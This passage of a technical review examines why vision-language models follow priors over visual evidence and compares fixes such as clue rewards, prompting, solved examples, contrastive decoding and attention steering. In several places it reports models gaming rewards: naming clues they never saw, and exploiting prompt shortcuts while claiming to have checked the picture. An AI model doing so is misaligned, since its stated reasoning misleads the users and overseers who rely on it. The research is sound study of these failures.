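The model gives eight responses to a question such as "What is the name of the landmark in this image?" A language model judges whether each answer is right and whether the reasoning mentions a clue from a prepared list. GRPO turns both judgments into advantages. The advantage for the right answer applies to the whole response, but the one for the clue applies only to the words that state it:

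advantage of a clue word = answer advantage + λ × (average response length / clue length) × clue advantage

With λ = 0.7, an average response of 1,000 tokens and a clue of 20 tokens, the clue advantage is multiplied by 0.7 × 50 = 35. This keeps a short clue from having too little influence on training. When the researchers spread the same total reward over the whole response, the model mentioned clues in 57.7% of its training responses, compared with 67.1% for ClueRL and 56.6% with no clue reward.

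Across three recognition tests, ClueRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 32.6% to 34.5% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 35.6% to 37.7%. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 33.8% and 36.8%, so the clue reward added 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points. None of the test entities appeared in the training data. In one test picture, the other versions of the 9B model misidentified the Dead Sea as the Sea of Galilee because of its shape, but the ClueRL version detected the evaporation ponds at the lake's southern end.

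Mentioning more clues does not guarantee better recognition. Another method, Perception-R1, rewards accurate statements about the picture in general. The 4B model trained this way mentioned clues more often than the one rewarded for answers alone (60.3% against 56.7%), but it was slightly less accurate on the pictures with clues (26.5% against 27.1%). The model may have stated the clues without using them.

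ClueRL's judge also reads the reasoning without seeing the picture. A model that has already guessed Saint Peter could therefore earn the clue reward by mentioning his keys, whether or not it detected them in the painting, so its clues need the same scrutiny as any other reason it gives.

### Does the reasoning show what the model used?

The model's written reasons may have led to its answer, or training may just have encouraged it to write in that format. Merely prompting a model to reason can strengthen its priors, so reasoning is not a safeguard in itself.

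The training described above leaves both possibilities open. Ma and colleagues took their example reasoning from models that had been given the answers, and they base rewards only on the triples, so a response that calls Iggy visible in its reasoning and then answers "None" would get the same reward as a consistent one. SAKE's expressions of uncertainty also came from a model that had been given the correct answers and told to sound unsure. But they have some basis in the smaller model's knowledge, because the search tags reflect its own repeated failures.

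In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between reasoning and answer on another task, rating the quality of pictures. They trained models from the same Qwen2.5-VL family with GRPO, then had each model rate a picture after replacing its reasoning with what it had written about a different one. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and human ratings of the actual picture, where 1 is perfect agreement.

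| Model | Own reasoning | Reasoning about another picture |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before GRPO | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7B, rewarded for accurate rankings | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32B, before GRPO | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before GRPO, the models followed misleading reasoning. Afterwards, the 7B models largely ignored it and rated the image itself, while the 32B model still relied on it considerably. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's answers while making them depend less on its stated reasoning. This effect may be weaker for names, because matching a name to a face or logo may require intermediate steps that judging blur does not.

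In a second experiment, which is more worrying for entity recognition, Li and colleagues added a "preliminary rating" of 4.50 or 1.50 to each prompt. For about 90% of the training pictures, the high rating went with good quality and the low one with poor quality. After training, the 7B model's correlation with human ratings was 0.88 when the preliminary ratings followed this pattern and −0.01 when they were reversed. Even a neutral sentence became a shortcut when it was repeated eight times for good pictures and given once for poor ones. Reversing this pattern lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.59.

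Rewarding a model for correctly identifying who is visible could teach the same kind of shortcut. If most training posts that say "out with" someone show that person, the model can earn the reward by reading the phrase alone, then write that it has checked the picture. But when the numerical hints were random during training, the model learned to ignore them, and its correlation stayed at 0.81 to 0.82 whichever way the hints pointed. This supports the earlier suggestion to balance the training posts so that their wording does not reveal who is visible.

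*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines whether written reasoning mentions the visual evidence that affects an answer. The researchers removed one object from each picture and measured how much the probabilities of eight models' answers changed. Faithful reasoning should mention an object more often when removing it changes those probabilities more. The average correlation between the two was only 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other for reasoning written before the answer, and 0.303 and 0.264 for explanations written afterwards. The models were prompted to reason but had no special training to check the picture, and a manual check found that about one in eight of the edits or their descriptions was faulty. The low correlations are a reason to test a model's reasoning, but they do not show that Ma and colleagues'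 model answers without using its reasoning.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) argues that a judge who sees only text cannot tell whether the image caused an answer, however carefully the judge reads the reasoning. The method therefore alters the model's internal features for the relevant image region and for comparable regions elsewhere, and rewards answers whose probability depends on the relevant region.

Two edits would test a trained model's reasoning on the Iggy error. The first keeps the post and picture but changes "Iggy is not visible" to "Iggy is visible" in the reasoning, then lets the model finish. If it still answers "None", the written check has little influence on the answer. The second keeps the post but replaces the photograph of Durant with one of Iggy. The model should now write that Iggy is visible and draw a box around him. Only the second test shows whether the check depends on the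 picture, because a model could pass the first with a check based on the wording of the post.

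## Corrections that leave the trained model unchanged

Many people who find a shortcut cannot retrain the model, because they use it through a paid service or lack the data and computing power. They can still change the prompt. With an open model, they can also change how it chooses words and how much weight it gives the picture.

### Wording the question

A neutral question avoids naming the thing in doubt or implying that it is there. For example, "What is the batter wearing?" is safer than "What logo appears on the baseball cap?" In the earlier experiment, adding the subject's name to questions about altered pictures lowered two models' scores by nearly 5 points.

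Posts are harder to handle because the name is part of the input. One solution is to show the model only the picture, ask who is visible, and compare the answer with the names in the post. This might have prevented the Iggy error, since the model recognised Durant from the photograph alone. It would not work for people the model can recognise only when given their names. For them, the question could list Iggy among several other people and ask which, if any, is visible.

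The words "if any" let the model reject every name without disputing the question. An explicit "not shown" option does the same, but the model may not use it. The grounded task already allows "None", and the model still drew a box for Iggy. Models can also use such an option inconsistently, as Qwen3-VL-32B did when it could answer "unknown" to questions about noisy or missing images.

The "not shown" option can also make a model miss visible entities. Suppose it prevents 20 false boxes for every 100 absent entities but loses 5 correct boxes for every 100 visible ones. If a share q of the named entities is absent from the pictures, the option helps when 20q > 5(1 − q), which means q is above 20%. It would help on Twitter-GMNER, where about 59% of the names are text-only, but perhaps not on a news archive whose photographs usually show the people named. A separate option for "visible, but identity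 unclear" would keep the model from using "not shown" for faces it cannot identify.

Prompting a model to look more carefully improves accuracy only a little. Vo and colleagues told five models from 2025 not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose from 17.1% to 18.9%. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised it to 19.8%. On the altered animals, an instruction to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%.

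Repeating the question and taking a majority vote is not much better. Over five attempts, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer about 93% of the time, so the vote would change few results.

Wording matters more when it triggers a skill the model already has. Molmo models can mark each object with a point before they count. Rewording "How many legs does this animal have?" as "Count the legs of this animal", and the other questions similarly, raised how often they pointed from 39% to 63% and their accuracy from 29.5% to 45.3%. The same change raised the accuracy of the five commercial models by only 1.2 percentage points.

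o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1% when it had tools for cropping and zooming, because it used them on just 30% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 51.6%, although they may have been easier. A user can crop the relevant region beforehand instead of relying on the model to do it.

### Adding solved examples

Wang and colleagues, whose October 2026 study helped to separate poor perception from priors, tested solved examples on five tasks: counting legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of road signs, judging which way an object faces, and judging where an object is relative to another. They used 650 pictures that fit the usual expectation and 510 that an image editor had altered to contradict it. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the picture only if both gave that answer.

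Each prompt contained up to 32 examples from the same task. The possible answers appeared about equally often, so a model couldn't improve just by copying the most common one. The examples also mixed ordinary and altered pictures where possible. The researchers averaged the results over ten sets of examples to reduce the influence of any one set.

Sixteen examples improved the overall accuracy of all five models with roughly 30 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL 32B (69.9% to 79.6%) to 30.3 points for Qwen3.5 27B (44.1% to 74.5%). Adding a misleading statement such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" to the question lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 examples raised it to 51.0% even with the statement present.

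The content of the examples matters. The table compares the same model's leg-counting accuracy with different sets of 16 examples, in a version of the test without random sampling of answers.

| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting legs | 54.4% |
| Counting drawn shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Naming the shapes of road signs | 25.2% |
| Counting legs, with the example pictures blanked out | 28.4% |

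Giving a model examples from a different task, or examples with wrong labels, can be worse than giving it none. On simple drawings, 32 examples with shuffled answers lowered Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%.

Vo and colleagues had found much less benefit for one model when they gave each model two examples, one normal animal and one with five legs. GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini improved only from 0.2% to 1.8% and sometimes rejected the labels as wrong. Wang and colleagues blame the small number of examples and the lack of variety in the examples' answers. Variety matters in such a test because 68 of the 91 altered animals had five legs, so a model could have scored 75% by copying "5" every time. But more examples may not help a model that rejects their labels.

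Solved examples have other limits:

- **Small models.** Sixteen examples lowered Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy at judging direction from 64.2% to 22.3%.
- **Missing skills.** Examples did not reliably help Qwen3-VL 32B count 8 to 16 drawn shapes, a task in which no familiar animal could mislead it.
- **Ordinary pictures.** On colours, Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on altered pictures but fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones. At these rates, the examples raise overall accuracy only if more than about 12% of pictures contradict the prior.
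- **Cost.** Prompts with 16 or 32 examples can exceed 100,000 tokens, which increases memory use and delay. Reusing the same examples lets a system cache part of this work.

The drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures is less certain for leg counting. The paper reports that Qwen3-VL 32B lost 7 points on ordinary animals, but the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on altered animals imply a gain of about 7 points.

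None of the five tasks involves recognising a named person. In the earlier tests on posts, worked examples mostly stopped models from adding names that only the picture suggested, but they did not reliably improve the boxes. A better set of examples for the Iggy error would pair similarly worded posts with different pictures, some showing the named person and some not.

### Subtracting the prior from the scores

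Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues published in 2024, changes how a model picks each word of its answer. The model scores the possible next words twice, once with the real picture and once with a copy distorted by noise. The copy contains little visual detail, so its scores mostly reflect the prior. The method then calculates

new score = (1 + α) × score with the real picture − α × score with the distorted picture

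The setting α controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a blue banana, and α = 1:

| Word | Real picture | Distorted picture | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| blue | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2 × 2.5 − 0.8 = 4.2 |
| green | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

Without the subtraction, the model would have answered "yellow", with a probability of 59% against 36% for "blue". With it, "blue" rises to 72% and "yellow" falls to 26%. The picture raised the score of "blue" by 1.7 and that of "yellow" by only 0.2, and the method amplifies this difference.

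A very unlikely word could also be chosen if the distortion lowered its score a lot. The method therefore keeps only words whose probability with the real picture is at least a set fraction of the top word's. A threshold of one-tenth would exclude "green" here.

The same calculation can overturn a correct answer. In one of the earlier cases, a post named Rory Calhoun, a person, but the picture showed a cat. Suppose the model has to choose the type of the name:

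| Type | Real picture | Distorted picture | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| other | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| location | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The text had led the model to the right type, but the subtraction increases the cat's influence and changes the answer to "other".

With α = 1, the top word loses to a rival whenever its lead is more than twice as large with the distorted picture as with the real one. For "yellow" over "blue", the lead was 2.0 with the distorted picture and 0.5 with the real one. For "person" over "other", it was 1.3 and 0.4. The rule applies whether or not the prior is right. It is safe when the real picture increases the lead of the correct answer, but risky when the picture is unclear or irrelevant, or when the answer should come from the text. In the grounded task, the subtraction would therefore make more sense for the decision about visibility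 than for the names and types.

### Raising the weight of the picture

Attention steering acts earlier, while the model is still processing its input. At each layer, attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each text and image token. Steering multiplies the weights of the image tokens by a chosen factor and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. If the image receives 20% of the attention, doubling its weights raises its share to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%.

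This can help if the model gives the picture too little weight, but it also strengthens anything misleading in the picture. Suppose that in the earlier photograph of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, the soccer receives 4% of the attention and the volleyball 6%. After doubling, the soccer receives 6.7% and the volleyball 10%, so the volleyball still gets one and a half times as much attention as the soccer.

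Fang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that more visual attention alone cannot stop a model from relying on its prior. The model also has to reject the misleading alternative, which is where their biased and unbiased cases differed most. They did not test steering, and they cite conflicting results from others who did.

An example from Vo and colleagues supports their argument. In its last layer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo, but it still answered "4". Attention maps are imperfect evidence of what a model uses, but a lack of attention to the circles is unlikely to explain this error.

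A more selective change worked better. Wang and colleagues used a probe to find the image tokens associated with the familiar subject, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. On ordinary pictures, blocking the subject's tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points. The method suits leg counting because the answer doesn't depend on the animal's identity, but blocking the tokens that identify Durant would remove the evidence that he is not Iggy.

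### The methods on one benchmark

Ma and colleagues, who built ViSiP-Bench, compared five of these corrections on Qwen3-VL-8B. One of them, PAI, steers attention and also subtracts the scores the model gives when it receives only the text. The table shows each method's results in percentages, along with the access and extra computation it needs.

| Method | Prior adherence | Filtered accuracy | Access | Extra cost |
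|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 51.3 | – | – |
| Look-first prompt | 40.6 | 53.0 | Prompt | A few words |
| Attention steering | 42.1 | 52.1 | Model internals | Little computation, but some tuning |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 39.2 | 55.5 | Scores for possible next words | A second run for each word |
| PAI | 39.0 | 55.2 | Internals and scores | A second run for each word, without the picture |
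| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.7 | 43.1 | Prompt | A longer answer |

The two methods that subtract scores did best, but they reduced adherence by less than 4 points. They differ by only about six of the 4,353 filtered items, too few to justify choosing the more complicated one. MAPS, the fine-tuning method, lowered adherence to 35.1%. The look-first prompt achieved more than half the improvement of contrastive decoding with almost no extra computation.

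The comparison does not show how the corrections affect answers to ordinary questions, because Ma and colleagues report general test scores only for the methods that retrain the model. The number of items answered correctly without the picture does not show this either. It is 147 in every row, presumably because the researchers reused the original model's blind answers. Anyone adopting score subtraction should therefore test it on ordinary questions too.

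Users of a closed model can rarely change its decoding or attention. If the service reports probabilities for every answer option, they can approximate contrastive decoding on multiple-choice questions by sending the real and distorted pictures separately and subtracting the distorted picture's log-probabilities from the real picture's. Otherwise, they can only change the prompt or the picture.

### Why prompted reasoning can make things worse

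Qwen3-VL-8B did worse when asked to reason step by step than with no correction at all. Ma and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the prior. One plausible mechanism is that the model's output becomes part of its input. If it begins with "This is a watermelon, and watermelons are round", it has added text that favors the usual answer before it describes the picture.

This explains only part of the drop, because filtered accuracy fell by 8.2 points while adherence rose by only 5.0. The other 3.1 points, after rounding, were extra wrong answers that did not match the prior, so reasoning must have caused other mistakes too.

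Training a model to check names against the picture can avoid some of this, because rewarding correct answers discourages reasoning that leads to a false bounding box. A prompt provides no such feedback. But the trained model's improvement may not come from its written reasoning.

Reasoning does not always hurt, either. In the earlier tests on posts, prompting Qwen2.5-VL-72B to reason reduced the number of names it added from the picture. Vo and colleagues had five models count altered chess pieces. The three trained to reason at length were correct 27 to 44% of the time, compared with about 9% for the other two. Across their tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell, perhaps partly because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning. When Wang and colleagues combined solved examples with built-in reasoning, a small Gemma model improved, but the larger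 Gemma and both Qwen3-VL models showed no consistent gain.

A safer prompt would ask for a short description of the relevant detail before any reasoning about what is normal. For posts, the model could write this description in a separate first call that leaves out the text, so that the name cannot influence it. The second call would receive the description, the post and the picture. This roughly doubles the number of calls, and an error in the description could mislead the model in the second call. Like any other correction, this method therefore needs to be compared with a plain prompt.
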